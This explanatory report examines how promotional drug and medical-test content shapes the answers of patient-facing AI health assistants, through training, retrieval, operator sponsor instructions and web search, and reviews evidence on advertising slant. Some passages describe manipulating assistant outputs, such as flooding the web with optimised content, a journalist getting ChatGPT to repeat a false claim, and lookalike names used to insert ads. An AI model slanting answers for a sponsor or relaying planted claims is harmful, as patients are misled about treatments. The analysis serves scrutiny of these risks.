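# Risks of grounding patient-facing AI assistants in promotional content

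## What grounding in promotional content means

Patient-facing AI assistants answer people's questions about symptoms, test results, drugs and treatments in ordinary conversation. Current ones run on large language models, which have learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Their answers are based on what other people have written, not on examining patients or running trials, and some of those people were writing to sell something.

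Grounding means basing an assistant's answers on chosen text, either by training the model on that text or by supplying it when someone asks a question. Developers do this largely to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes plausible but unfounded statements. But if the chosen text is advertising, or is written like it, the assistant can accurately repeat a sales pitch to a patient while sounding like an impartial adviser.

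Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of all adults, 22% use them to learn about treatments, where companies promoting treatments have most to gain. Among the health users, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. But these ratings reflect users' impressions, and a person who receives a slanted answer has no obvious reason to rate it lower.

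### Who runs the assistant

General chatbots take questions on any subject, including health. OpenAI announced a dedicated health area of ChatGPT in January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. It opened the feature to American adults in July, and they can now connect their medical records and wellness apps, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft designed its equivalent, Copilot Health, to favour certain publishers. *Introducing Copilot Health* describes giving more weight to health organisations in 50 countries, which Microsoft's clinical team checks against principles from the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body. Users may also see articles from Harvard Health, according to *About Copilot Health*. Copilot Health can presumably still draw on other publishers when the favoured ones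 have nothing on the question.

Drug makers also run assistants, and their choices of sources vary widely. According to Pfizer's *How it Works*, the company's public assistant, Health Answers, summarises material from outside publishers such as Harvard Health Publishing, Healthline and First Databank, journal abstracts from the National Library of Medicine, and pages from US health agencies. When these sources don't contain enough to answer a question, the assistant generates an answer from the open internet and labels it "unverified". Pfizer states in *Our Promise* that the service operates independently of the rest of the company.

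Ostro is an assistant that the software company Veeva sells to drug makers for use on their brand websites. In *The End of One-Way Marketing*, Goudie (2026) describes a patient who sees a targeted advertisement, lands on the brand's site and types a question. The assistant answers from material that the drug maker's own reviewers have already approved, then recommends more approved material. Veeva is open about the commercial purpose, and its *AI-Powered Brand Engagement* advertises a 264% lift in enrolment of patients new to a brand and a 400% improvement in "competitive therapy switching". These are the vendor's own figures, presented without a baseline or study design, so they are better evidence of what drug makers want to buy than of what the product achieves.

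Clinics and hospitals usually put their assistants alongside the patient's records. In August, Atlantic Health (2026), a not-for-profit system centred on New Jersey, announced an assistant that draws on the patient's record. Patients can use it to book a same-day appointment with an Atlantic Health doctor in a few clicks. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) lists other examples at Hartford HealthCare, Sutter Health and Reid Health.

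Telehealth companies sell consultations, tests and prescription drugs online, so their AI assistants sit in the same app as the shop. The American company Hims & Hers launched an assistant in May 2026 to explain laboratory results. Hims & Hers' *Meet Labs AI* says the answers come from a curated medical knowledge base and "not the open internet". When results look worrying, the assistant suggests consulting a licensed clinician, whom the customer can reach on the same platform. In August the company added an assistant for women on its weight-loss programme and described itself as a single company that owns the whole path from intake and prescriber access to the pharmacy and later support.

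An assistant's answers may be based on material that its operator did not publish. Pfizer's service relies mainly on other publishers, while a general chatbot with no drug to sell may draw on a brand's website. Words like "curated", "vetted" and "approved" mean that someone selected the sources, but they don't identify who did or what that party stood to gain. A closed collection excludes bad web pages, along with any rival treatment that its owner preferred not to cover.

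### How text gets into an answer

A page that a drug maker publishes about its migraine drug can affect an assistant's answers in several ways, some easier to notice than others.

The earliest is pretraining. Developers collect a large amount of text, much of it from the web, and have the model repeatedly predict the next word, adjusting its internal numbers after each error. Phrases and associations that are frequent in the text become more likely in the model's output. If the migraine page and many pages like it describe the drug as a breakthrough, the model may too. The model doesn't store the page as a separate document, so neither the patient nor the developer can usually trace a sentence back to it.

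Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with preferred answers, to give it a particular style or specialty. A company that wrote these pairs from its marketing material would be training the model to repeat the company's claims about its product.

Retrieval changes what the model receives without changing the model itself. When the patient asks about migraine, software turns the question into a search of the web or a private collection and selects a handful of matching passages. It gives the model these passages with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. Ostro and Health Answers both work this way. Retrieval makes citation possible, which helps anyone who wants to check the answer. But because the model receives only a handful of passages, a single page can supply nearly the whole answer.

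Finally, the operator (the company that runs the assistant) can add text directly to the prompt, the full input to the model, most of which the patient never sees. Much of this text is harmless, such as instructions about length and tone. It can also include a sponsor instruction, which directs the model to favour or mention a paying company's product. An advertisement in a box beside the answer is different because it need not affect the answer. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026) note in *Advertising and large language models* that OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and says they do not influence its answers.

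In the same commentary, Crossman and colleagues warn that a well-funded person or organisation could flood the internet with search-optimised articles, reviews and inflated achievements until a model's output reflected an endorsement that hardly any independent source had given. They offer no data on how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible because it requires only publishing content, not access to the assistant.

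### From brand website to systematic review

A promotional source is a text whose publisher or sponsor gains if the reader chooses the product or service it describes. A neutral source is one whose publisher does not gain from the reader's choice and sets out to report benefits, harms and alternatives. Much health text falls between the two.

| Source | Stake in the reader's choice | What a patient typically finds |
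|---|---|---|
| Branded drug site | The maker sells the drug | Benefits, risk information, help with cost or with finding a prescriber |
| Unbranded disease-awareness site | The sponsor sells a treatment for the condition | Symptoms, a quiz, encouragement to see a doctor |
| Clinic page | The clinic sells the visit, test or procedure | A description of the service and a booking link |
| Sponsored article | The sponsor pays the publisher | Something close to journalism, with a disclosure |
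| Official drug label | The maker drafts it and a regulator approves it | Approved uses, doses, warnings, trial results |
| Clinical guideline | Often none for the issuing body, though panel members may have industry ties | Recommendations that weigh several options |
| Systematic review | Often none for the reviewers | Combined results of all the trials that meet stated criteria |

Branded sites are easy to classify because anyone can see whose they are. In the United States, they also carry risk information because the fair balance rule requires prescription drug advertisements to present risks and benefits comparably. Unbranded sites are harder to classify. A company with the leading drug for a condition can profit from a site that never names the drug, because more diagnoses tend to mean more prescriptions. Every sentence on such a site may be correct, and a filter that removed pages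 containing brand names would miss it.

A drug's maker has a stake in its official label, but a regulator controls the text, which is usually thorough about harms and contains little about alternatives. An assistant that relied on labels alone could give a long list of side effects and almost no information on whether a cheaper drug would be adequate. Guidelines and systematic reviews aren't automatically neutral either. A review of trials that one company designed will reflect that company's choice of comparison. Mixed cases are also common. Pfizer selected Healthline partly for its editorial independence, but Healthline also sells advertising.

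The basic difficulty with promotional text remains even when every figure in it is right. Accuracy is a separate question, and researchers have measured how far health advertising departs from the evidence.

### One drug, described twice

Tavorel is an invented heart drug, tested in an invented five-year trial. Ten thousand people take the drug and ten thousand similar people take nothing. Of those who take it, 300 (3%) have a heart attack, compared with 400 (4%) of those who don't. But 200 (2%) of those who take it have serious bleeding, compared with 100 (1%) of those who don't.

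The benefit can be expressed in three ways:

- Absolute risk reduction: 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point
- Relative risk reduction: (4% − 3%) ÷ 4% = 25%
- Number needed to treat: 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates. Dividing it by the untreated rate gives the relative reduction, the share of heart attacks that the drug prevents. The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction, written as a decimal. Here it is 100, meaning that, on average, 100 people must take Tavorel for five years for one of them to avoid a heart attack. Of those 100, 96 would have had no heart attack anyway, and 3 have one despite the drug.

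The drug also raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%, an absolute increase of 1 percentage point and a relative increase of 100%. The number needed to harm is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, so there is one extra serious bleed for every 100 people who take the drug. The drug therefore causes as many serious bleeds as it prevents heart attacks. Whether it is worth taking depends on how bad each event would be for the patient.

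A relative figure also leaves out the patient's starting risk. If a younger patient's five-year risk of a heart attack is 0.4% and the drug still removes a quarter of it, the risk falls to 0.3%, and the number needed to treat becomes 1,000. "25% fewer heart attacks" is as true for this patient as for anyone in the trial. But if the added risk of bleeding stays at one percentage point, treating 1,000 such people prevents one heart attack and causes ten serious bleeds.

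A copywriter working from the trial might produce this:

> Tavorel lowers the risk of heart attack by 25%. That result comes from a five-year trial of 20,000 adults. In the same trial, 98% of people taking Tavorel had no serious bleeding. Tavorel is one tablet, once a day. Ask your doctor about Tavorel.

A pharmacist with nothing to sell might write:

> In a five-year trial, 4 in 100 untreated people had a heart attack, compared with 3 in 100 people taking Tavorel. Serious bleeding rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. An older, cheaper drug works about as well.

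Now a patient asks an assistant whether Tavorel is worth taking. With the copywriter's passage as its only source, a faithful answer would look something like this:

> In a five-year trial of 20,000 adults, Tavorel lowered the risk of heart attack by 25%, and 98% of the people who took it had no serious bleeding. You take it once a day. Your doctor can help you decide whether it is right for you.

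With the pharmacist's passage, it would be closer to this:

> In a five-year trial, Tavorel cut heart attacks from 4 in 100 people to 3 in 100, and serious bleeding rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. An older, cheaper drug works about as well, so it makes sense to ask your doctor about both.

The answer based on the copywriter's passage contains no false statements. But it gives the benefit as a relative figure, without the 4% needed to judge its size. It gives the harm as a reassuring 98%, without mentioning that the figure was 99% among people who took nothing. It also leaves out the older drug, which is probably the omission that matters most to the patient. The trial compared Tavorel with no treatment, but the patient could also take the older drug, which is cheap and protects against heart attacks about as well.

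### Faithful, true and still misleading

An answer is faithful if its source supports every claim in it, and accurate if every claim is true. Its balance depends on what it includes, leaves out and stresses about benefits, harms, alternatives and uncertainty, given the decision the patient faces. The assistant's answer based on the copywriter's passage about Tavorel is faithful and accurate but not balanced. Someone checking it line by line against either the passage or the trial report would find no error. To notice the missing drug, the checker has to start from what a patient would need to know and look outside the source.

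A model that departed from the copywriter's passage to mention the older drug, which it had learned about in training, would therefore score worse on faithfulness but serve the patient better. Designers who keep answers closer to the source usefully reduce hallucination, but when the source is promotional, they also pass on its slant more reliably.

Existing safeguards mostly concern that link. Pfizer filters its assistant's answers for faithfulness to the source material. The company also has independent clinicians sample answers and compare them with practice guidelines, which comes closer to testing for balance. For brand websites, Goudie writes that there is "no tolerance for hallucinations" and presents using only approved material as the remedy. An assistant limited to a brand's approved material is unlikely to mention a cheaper competitor.

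Moving promotional text into a chatbot's answer makes matters worse because it removes cues about the source. On Tavorel's own website, readers can tell from the logo and layout what sort of text this is. The two answers above lack those cues and have much the same tone. As Crossman and colleagues point out, search engines let people compare several sources before deciding which to trust, whereas a chatbot combines them into one account. Citations restore some of the missing cues for patients who follow them.

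Omissions may deserve at least as much attention as invented claims. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, a viewpoint article by Liu, cites a 2025 evaluation of clinical summaries in which 1.47% of outputs contained hallucinations and 3.45% had clinically significant omissions. These rates come from structured summarising and may not carry over to open conversation with patients. The omission rate also covers only what a model drops from its source. The Tavorel omission happens earlier, when the copywriter decides what to include, so comparing a summary with its source would not detect it.

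Research on patient-facing chatbots has rarely examined who wrote the text behind an answer. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that give patients information about long-term conditions, found through searches in April and May 2025. None of the studies' stated aims concerns who wrote that text. All 24 evaluated accuracy, most often with small panels of experts, but a panel grading accuracy alone would have had to give the copywriter's version of Tavorel full marks. Many also scored how easy the answers were to read. A few rated comprehensiveness, which could in principle catch a missing alternative, and one compared chatbots' advice on hip and knee arthritis with a surgical society's guidelines.

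## How promotional health information departs from the evidence

Tavorel and its copywriter are invented, so readers may reasonably ask how closely real drug advertising resembles the example. The United States and New Zealand are the only countries that explicitly allow direct-to-consumer advertising, in which drug makers promote prescription drugs to the public. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) puts American spending on this advertising at $6 billion in 2016 and over $10 billion in 2024.

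Most of the evidence comes from content studies, in which researchers check a sample of advertisements, websites or posts against a fixed list of questions and count the answers. The counts show what a text contains and leaves out, but not what readers took from it. This is a drawback for studying television viewers, but it matters less for assistants because they work from the text.

### Claims about benefit

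Outright false claims seem to be rare in prescription drug advertising, at least on American television. For *Content analysis of false and misleading claims in television advertising*, Faerber and Kreling (2014) sampled 84 prescription and 84 nonprescription drug advertisements from national news broadcasts between 2008 and 2010. They identified the claim each advertisement emphasised most, based on repetition, duration and placement, and trained coders compared it with the evidence.

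| Most-emphasised claim | Prescription drugs | Nonprescription drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Objectively true | 43% | 23% |
| Potentially misleading | 55% | 61% |
| False | 2% | 17% |

The 17% comes from Faerber's dissertation, *Systematic Assessment of True, Misleading and False Claims in Advertisements* (2012). The article's abstract has 7%, which must be a misprint because it would make the column add up to only 91%.

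The middle row is the hardest to interpret. Faerber and Kreling called a claim potentially misleading if it left out important information, exaggerated, expressed an opinion or associated the drug with a lifestyle. The row therefore includes both advertisements that only suggest the drug's users are happy and advertisements that omit a crucial fact, so the 55% can't be read as a rate of deception. Still, a filter that caught every false statement would let through 98% of the main claims in the prescription advertisements, including all the potentially misleading ones.

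When drug advertisements quantify a benefit, they tend to give the relative risk reduction rather than the absolute one. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* (Othman, Vitry and Roughead, 2009) reviewed 24 studies of advertisements aimed at doctors and pharmacists in 26 countries. Three of the studies counted absolute risk reductions and found one among 549 advertisements. Four looked for a number needed to treat and found none. In one of these studies, from Australia, 13 of 174 advertisements gave a relative reduction and only 2 gave the data needed to calculate the absolute one. Most of the others gave no figure for risk. The studies are old, and nearly all used convenience samples of journals, so the exact proportions may not hold today, but practice would have to have changed a great deal for absolute figures to be common.

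Drug makers' websites contain more numbers than their print advertisements do, and they favor benefits in a similar way. *Cancer Drug Websites More Likely to Offer Data on Benefits Than Risks* (Mezher, 2016) describes a study of 65 websites for cancer-related drugs by researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the research firm RTI International. The sites used relative figures more often for benefits than for risks, as Tavorel's copywriter did.

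For example, the maker of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, announced in a press release that the drug had reduced clinical decline by 27% over 18 months compared with placebo. The release also gave the difference as 0.45 points, but did not mention that the scale has 18 points. A 27% reduction equal to 0.45 points implies that patients on placebo worsened by about 1.7 points (0.45 ÷ 0.27) and patients on lecanemab by about 1.2. It is uncertain whether anyone would notice a difference of 0.45 points. Wang and colleagues weigh this difference against a 12.6% risk of brain swelling and documented cases of fatal brain haemorrhage.

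News coverage then repeated the press release's framing. Most definitions count a news article as independent of the drug maker, so an assistant whose search excluded the company's own pages would still retrieve the 27% figure. The television campaign gave no figure for benefit. It showed older adults enjoying meaningful activities to upbeat music and mentioned the risk of brain bleeding only in the fine print.

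A benefit can also be real and correctly measured but of unclear value to the patient. Drug trials often save time and money by using surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as a laboratory value or tumour size, that stand in for outcomes patients care about. In cancer, a common one is progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies. A drug can delay a tumour's growth without extending anyone's life, but many people take longer progression-free survival to mean longer life. Wang and colleagues found that most of the new cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 relied on surrogate endpoints for approval, and that fewer than a third had evidence of an overall survival benefit.

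An advertisement can report a drug's effect on tumours accurately without telling patients what they want to know, which is whether they will live longer. In 2008 the FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer because early studies showed a modest effect on tumour growth. The follow-up trial did not show that women taking it lived longer, and they risked life-threatening side effects. The FDA revoked the approval in 2011, so for three years an advertisement could have accurately cited the tumour results.

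The FDA notes in *Completed Research Projects* that television advertisements for cancer drugs cite surrogate endpoints such as progression-free survival and response rate. The copywriter is not solely to blame, since a company can only advertise what its trial measured, and the regulator accepted the measurement. But the missing explanation matters to people. In a May 2025 experiment with 1,105 participants, Cherla, a researcher at the London School of Economics, found that willingness to take a new cancer drug fell by 14.6 percentage points when people learned that its approval rested on an unvalidated surrogate endpoint.

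Testimonials offer personal experience instead of measurement. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* (Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues, 2025) found personal anecdotes in a third of 982 Instagram and TikTok posts, and in half of those about full-body MRI scans. A patient who felt better after a treatment can't know how they would have felt without it. Stories about tests are even more misleading, because someone whose scan found a small tumour will naturally believe that the scan saved their life, though some tumours would never have caused any trouble. A person who had needless surgery would therefore tell the same grateful story as someone who benefited.

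### Harms, late and without numbers

Under the fair balance rule, American prescription drug advertisements rarely omit risks entirely. They are unbalanced in how precisely they describe the risks and where they place them. A content study reported in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2018) found no television drug advertisement that gave the risks as numbers. In the same study, 13% of the advertisements, all for diabetes drugs, suggested that the drugs could reduce weight or blood pressure, although they were not approved for either use.

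The FDA and RTI study of cancer drug websites gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers applied the same test to benefits and risks. In their summary, *How Is Quantitative Information Communicated on Oncology Prescription Drug Websites?*, Sullivan, Aikin and Squiers report that the consumer pages gave numbers for every benefit on 38.5% of the sites (25) and for every risk on 3.1% (2). The pages for health professionals gave numbers more often for benefits (86.1%) but hardly more often for risks (6.2%).

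The gap somewhat overstates the slant, because a cancer drug may have two or three claimed benefits but dozens of side effects, so putting a number on every risk is much harder than putting one on every benefit. Nearly all the sites gave a number for at least one risk, usually on the professional pages. Even so, a patient reading the consumer pages would more often learn how likely the drug was to help than how likely it was to cause each kind of harm.

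Advertisements mention harms far more often in some countries than in others. Of the studies of journal advertisements that Othman and colleagues reviewed, five found side effects mentioned in around 14% of advertisements or less, in countries including India, Finland and Switzerland. Two others found them mentioned in over 80% of advertisements in the United States, Denmark, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. An assistant that searches the web in English may retrieve pages written for several countries, and a page meant for a country with weak advertising rules looks much like any other.

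Advertisements can also make harms easy to overlook through where and how they present them. According to Wang and colleagues, consumer advertisements present harms in long lists in small type, which obscure how common or serious each one is. *Do advertisements for antihypertensive drugs in Australia promote quality prescribing?*, a study of blood pressure drug advertisements aimed at prescribers, found harms mostly confined to the fine print. Faerber found that television advertisements for prescription drugs had more distracting elements after the main claim than those for nonprescription drugs, because the background music kept playing.

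Small type and music disappear when software turns a page into plain text, so an assistant that receives the whole page might do better in that respect than a human reader. But if it receives only the passage that best matches the question, it could get the benefits described at the top of the page without the risks described at the bottom.

Sellers of medical tests leave out far more. In January 2024, Nickel and colleagues searched Instagram and TikTok for posts about five tests that companies and influencers promote to healthy people despite little evidence that the tests benefit them. One test uses a hormone to estimate a woman's remaining egg supply, and sellers falsely promote it as a fertility test. Another checks a blood sample for signs of more than 50 cancers. The sampled accounts had a total of 194 million followers.

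| Test | Posts mentioning benefits | Mentioning harms | Mentioning overdiagnosis or overuse | From accounts with a financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-body MRI | 80.5% | 20.0% | 17.4% | 50.3% |
| Multicancer blood test | 99.0% | 30.5% | 2.5% | 45.2% |
| Egg supply hormone | 77.6% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 84.2% |
| Gut microbiome | 91.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 87.8% |
| Testosterone | 86.8% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 72.6% |
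| All five | 87.1% | 14.7% | 6.1% | 68.0% |

The main danger of most of these tests is overdiagnosis, which means diagnosing a healthy person with something that would never have harmed them, and 94% of the posts did not mention it. Posts about the multicancer test mentioned harms most often, but 39 of the 60 that did also played them down.

The odds of mentioning any harm were about a quarter as high for posts from accounts with a financial interest, such as a discount code or a paid partnership, as for other posts. Given the totals, roughly one in twelve of these posts mentioned a harm, compared with more than one in four of the others. Posts from accounts with a financial interest also had about six times the odds of a promotional tone (odds ratio 6.34, 95% confidence interval 4.39 to 9.17). Nickel and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between the accounts, and the tests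 with the most commercial posts may attract less careful people.

Only 6.4% of posts cited scientific evidence, but those posts had nearly twelve times the odds of mentioning harms. Physicians were also more likely than other individuals to mention harms. A real citation may therefore be a more useful signal than the medium when choosing sources, and excluding all social media would also remove the careful posts.

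Online pharmacies fall somewhere between drug makers and influencers. About half of those in *Fair Balance of Prescription Drug Information* published drug information on their websites. Of these, 90.3% described benefits and about 85% described risks, but only 42.1% gave a fair balance of the two, and about 17% exaggerated the benefits. Checking only whether a site mentioned risks would have passed about twice as many sites as checking for fair balance. Pharmacies can copy from the official labels of the products they sell. Clinics that sell unproven treatments often have no such text, so the pharmacy figures are probably a poor guide to what the clinics' pages contain.

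### The option nobody is selling

Advertisers have little reason to mention competing drugs, and even less to mention alternatives such as walking. In the Australian study of blood pressure drugs, the advertisements almost never mentioned lifestyle measures, though these should come first for many patients with high blood pressure. The advertisements often gave a drug's price in small print but did not compare prices with those of other drugs.

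According to *Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements Can Paradoxically Increase Intentions to Adopt Lifestyle Changes*, 73% of the American television advertisements for cholesterol drugs in an earlier census made explicit claims about whether diet or exercise works. About two thirds of those gave a mixed message, roughly that diet and exercise are important but not always enough. They mentioned lifestyle changes mainly as something the viewer had already tried. An assistant summarising such an advertisement could truthfully say that it recommends diet and exercise, but omit that it also presents them as not always enough.

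Some promotional material omits comparisons with other treatments because the evidence doesn't exist. Most trials compare a new drug with a placebo, and regulators don't require a comparison with existing treatments. A new antidepressant joins more than 20 established ones, as Wang and colleagues point out, and its maker may have no trial comparing it with any of them. Even an honest copywriter would then have little to say about how it compares. Readers can't tell whether a page omits a comparison because the result was unfavourable or because nobody did the study.

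When promotional content encourages healthy people to take a test, the alternative it leaves out is usually doing nothing. Half the posts that Nickel and colleagues examined urged viewers to get tested, including 73% of those about testosterone. Declining a test costs nothing and avoids the risk of a needless diagnosis, but it has no manufacturer to promote it.

These omissions matter more because most of the drugs advertised heavily on American television are not clearly better than the alternatives. Patel, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic Value of Drugs Frequently Marketed Using Direct-to-Consumer Television Advertising*, listed the 81 drugs with the most television advertising between 2015 and 2021 and looked up how official assessment agencies in Canada, France and Germany had rated them against existing treatments. Of the 73 drugs with a rating, 20 (27.4%) offered at least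 a moderate improvement. Manufacturers spent $22.3 billion advertising the rated drugs, including $15.9 billion on the other 53.

A drug with a low rating here offers little or no advance over existing treatments, but it may still work. The low-rated group included a well-known aid to stopping smoking. Patel and colleagues used the most favourable rating they could find for each drug, so the share of real advances may be lower than 27.4%. They suggest that doctors recognise and prescribe major advances without prompting from commercials, so companies have more reason to advertise other drugs.

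That selection makes leaving out the alternatives more serious. For nearly three quarters of the most heavily advertised drugs, an existing treatment was about as good or only slightly worse by these ratings. The makers of these drugs also have the largest budgets for publishing text for the public. Patel and colleagues did not measure web publishing, but it seems likely to follow television spending. If it does, an assistant will find the most promotional material on the drugs for which a patient most needs a comparison.

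### The case for advertising

According to *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising*, defenders of advertising argue that it increases the use of effective treatments for undertreated conditions such as depression. Someone who has been miserable for two years may learn from a commercial that this is treatable. An unbranded website about depression could do the same, whatever its sponsor's motives.

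Some evidence suggests that people act on drug advertising. *Self-reported responsiveness to direct-to-consumer drug advertising and medication use* cites surveys in which between 10% and 35% of respondents had talked to a doctor about a condition or drug because of advertising. *Physicians Treating Alzheimer's Disease Patients Should Be Aware that Televised Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* reports that other research has linked advertising to more doctor visits and, for certain drugs, to patients taking their medicine more reliably. Drug advertisements can also strengthen people's intentions to change their lifestyle, contrary to what many critics would expect.

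These findings are consistent with the defence but don't prove it. More visits could mean that people with untreated depression are getting help, or that people with ordinary tiredness are asking for testosterone. A study would have to follow the extra visitors and find out how many were ill. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argues in a petition that drug advertisements bring "no measurable public health benefit", but that claim is also too strong if nobody has measured the benefit well. Separate research examines whether advertising changes what doctors prescribe.

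The second argument for drug makers' text is that regulation makes it more reliable than much other online content. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* points out that advertisements must be consistent with the FDA-approved label and present a balanced view, a standard that applies in no other consumer market. Advertisements are also public, so anyone can complain about them. Sales visits to doctors are private, and a study of visits in the United States, Canada and France found that sales representatives rarely mentioned serious adverse events.

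The television figures are consistent with this. False main claims were about eight times as common in advertisements for nonprescription drugs as in those for prescription drugs. Different agencies oversee the two kinds of advertising, and Faerber suggests that the difference in regulation may be the reason, though the products differ too. Some evidence also suggests that standards can improve. In four Australian studies using the same methods, the share of misleading journal advertisements was 31% in 1986 and 1987, 16% in 1989 and 8% in 1994, although a different investigator led the last study.

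A drug maker's page is probably a better source than an anonymous forum post for a dose, a list of side effects or an approved use. Patients' posts can describe what a treatment feels like from day to day, which no label does, but a reader can't tell from them how common those experiences are. Excluding every promotional page could therefore make an assistant less accurate if unregulated text took its place. This advantage is limited, however, because the rules on promotion do much more to prevent false statements than to make companies mention the alternatives they leave out.

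### Neutral sources have a slant too

Grounding assistants in the medical literature instead would not necessarily remove commercial influence, because drug companies pay for much of that literature. In one American study that Othman and colleagues reviewed, 58% of the original research cited in journal advertisements was funded by the drug's manufacturer or had an author affiliated with it.

In a 2017 systematic review for Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with those that had no industry sponsor. The sponsored studies more often reached results and conclusions favourable to the product. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so an assistant that ranked trials by the quality of their methods could still end up with a selection that favours the sponsors' products. Even in a well-run trial, a company can influence the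 outcome through its choice of comparison, dose or endpoint.

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the study's results support. In 2010, Boutron and colleagues found that spin was common in the abstracts, or short summaries, of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference between the groups. An abstract might emphasise a secondary outcome that improved, or a subgroup of patients who did well. Abstracts are free to read when full papers often are not, so many people see only the abstract, and software can collect abstracts most easily. Positive findings help companies promote their products, but independent academics also use spin because such findings help their careers.

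Studies with positive results also appear in print faster than studies with negative ones. A fair summary of everything published on a new drug may therefore be too favourable until the negative trials appear.

Official documents have other gaps. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important to the approval decision. The missing information was in the FDA's review documents, which can run to hundreds of pages. The agency's short public summaries can also be incomplete. The summary for tarlatamab, a lung cancer drug, does not mention that the main trial had no control group.

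Unlike promotional material, patient leaflets tend to emphasize harms over benefits. The FDA's guide to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, lists side effects without saying how likely the drug is to help. European leaflets also lack information on benefits. An assistant that relied on these documents might frighten people away from a drug that would help them.

Promotional and neutral sources do differ, but less cleanly than those terms suggest. Advertisements consistently favour the product, while neutral sources can be slanted either way, as with the optimistic abstract and the gloomy leaflet. Some neutral sources also include information that advertisements nearly always omit, such as absolute rates or a comparison with older drugs. Combining several kinds of source should cancel out part of the slant, but not the part that comes from the trial itself, because the brand website, the journal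 abstract, the official label and the newspaper article may all depend on one study that the manufacturer designed. If they do, an assistant that cites all four will appear to have four sources in agreement but will be relying on a single study.

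## How promotional pages reach an assistant through search

Patients don't see how an assistant picks its sources when it searches the web. A seller's page can gain an advantage at every stage, from how the assistant words its queries to which passages it uses.

### From the question to the links

A patient might ask an assistant, "my doctor wants me on Tavorel, is it worth it?" The model might turn this into three searches, for the drug's benefits, side effects and reviews. Chatbots usually hide these searches, but the APIs that companies offer to software developers reveal them, along with the pages found. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, then sent the same questions through the APIs. The questions were about American home internet and business software, and the models were small, so the exact percentages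 may not hold for medical questions, though the mechanism is probably much the same.

ChatGPT wrote new search queries for every answer and added brand names from the model's training data. If it does this with medicines, a general question about migraine treatment could trigger a search for the best-known migraine drug. A brand name in the query helps the brand's owner, which has often published the most pages using that name. Independent reviews tend to use the generic name or cover a whole class of drugs.

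The search software then ranks pages, largely by how closely their meaning matches the queries. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website so that a famous site's popularity wouldn't distort the result. Pages whose best paragraph matched people's questions more closely by one standard deviation (a typical difference between pages) had 15.5% more citations. A closer match between the title and the questions was associated with 14.1% more citations overall, but there was no such association for ChatGPT, which searches in its own words.

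A company that knows what patients ask can therefore write a paragraph for each question. Researchers write systematic reviews mostly for other researchers, so a review may match a patient's question less closely even when it answers it better. The advantage of a close match was smaller and less consistent on companies' own websites (5.2%) than on third-party ones (25.7%). This makes brand websites somewhat less of a concern, but sponsored articles also appear on third-party sites.

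Search can also return irrelevant pages whose names resemble those of trusted institutions. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded the links that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above the search results) gave for mental health questions. One question about anxiety medication returned a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise, alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. Nguyen and colleagues found no misleading health content on the irrelevant pages, but they warn that someone could deliberately use lookalike names to get product advertising into the results.

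A page only has to match the query better than competing pages do, which is easy if nobody else has written about the subject. Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a BBC journalist tricked ChatGPT into telling other users he was a renowned hot dog eating champion. Presumably no other page discussed his hot dog eating. Sellers' pages about a new test or an unusual treatment may likewise have no competition if nobody else has written about it.

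The model receives only the passages near the top of the ranking. In Chen and Koudas's replay, every page that ChatGPT cited had appeared in its own search results. Search results explained 32% of the differences in citations between pages on the same website, compared with 2.8% for the pages' own properties. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average and Gemini cited ten, so a single seller's page could be half of the sources shown in a ChatGPT answer.

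Counting links shows which pages an assistant displays, but it is a less certain guide to which ones shaped the answer. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 realistic health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked the AI Overviews against their cited pages. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well on physicians' marking criteria as those with sources. Google's model may have answered mostly from its training and found links afterwards, although Agnoli and colleagues couldn't establish this.

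### Stem cell clinics

Clinics in many countries sell unproven stem cell treatments for autism, cerebral palsy and Alzheimer's disease, and publish a lot about them. *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* (2024), a post on the stem cell blog The Niche, described an AI Overview on cerebral palsy that was largely wrong and seemed to draw on a for-profit clinic in Ukraine. The Niche also complained that, in ordinary search results, Google ranked a Ukrainian clinic's website as though it were the world's expert on stem cells for autism.

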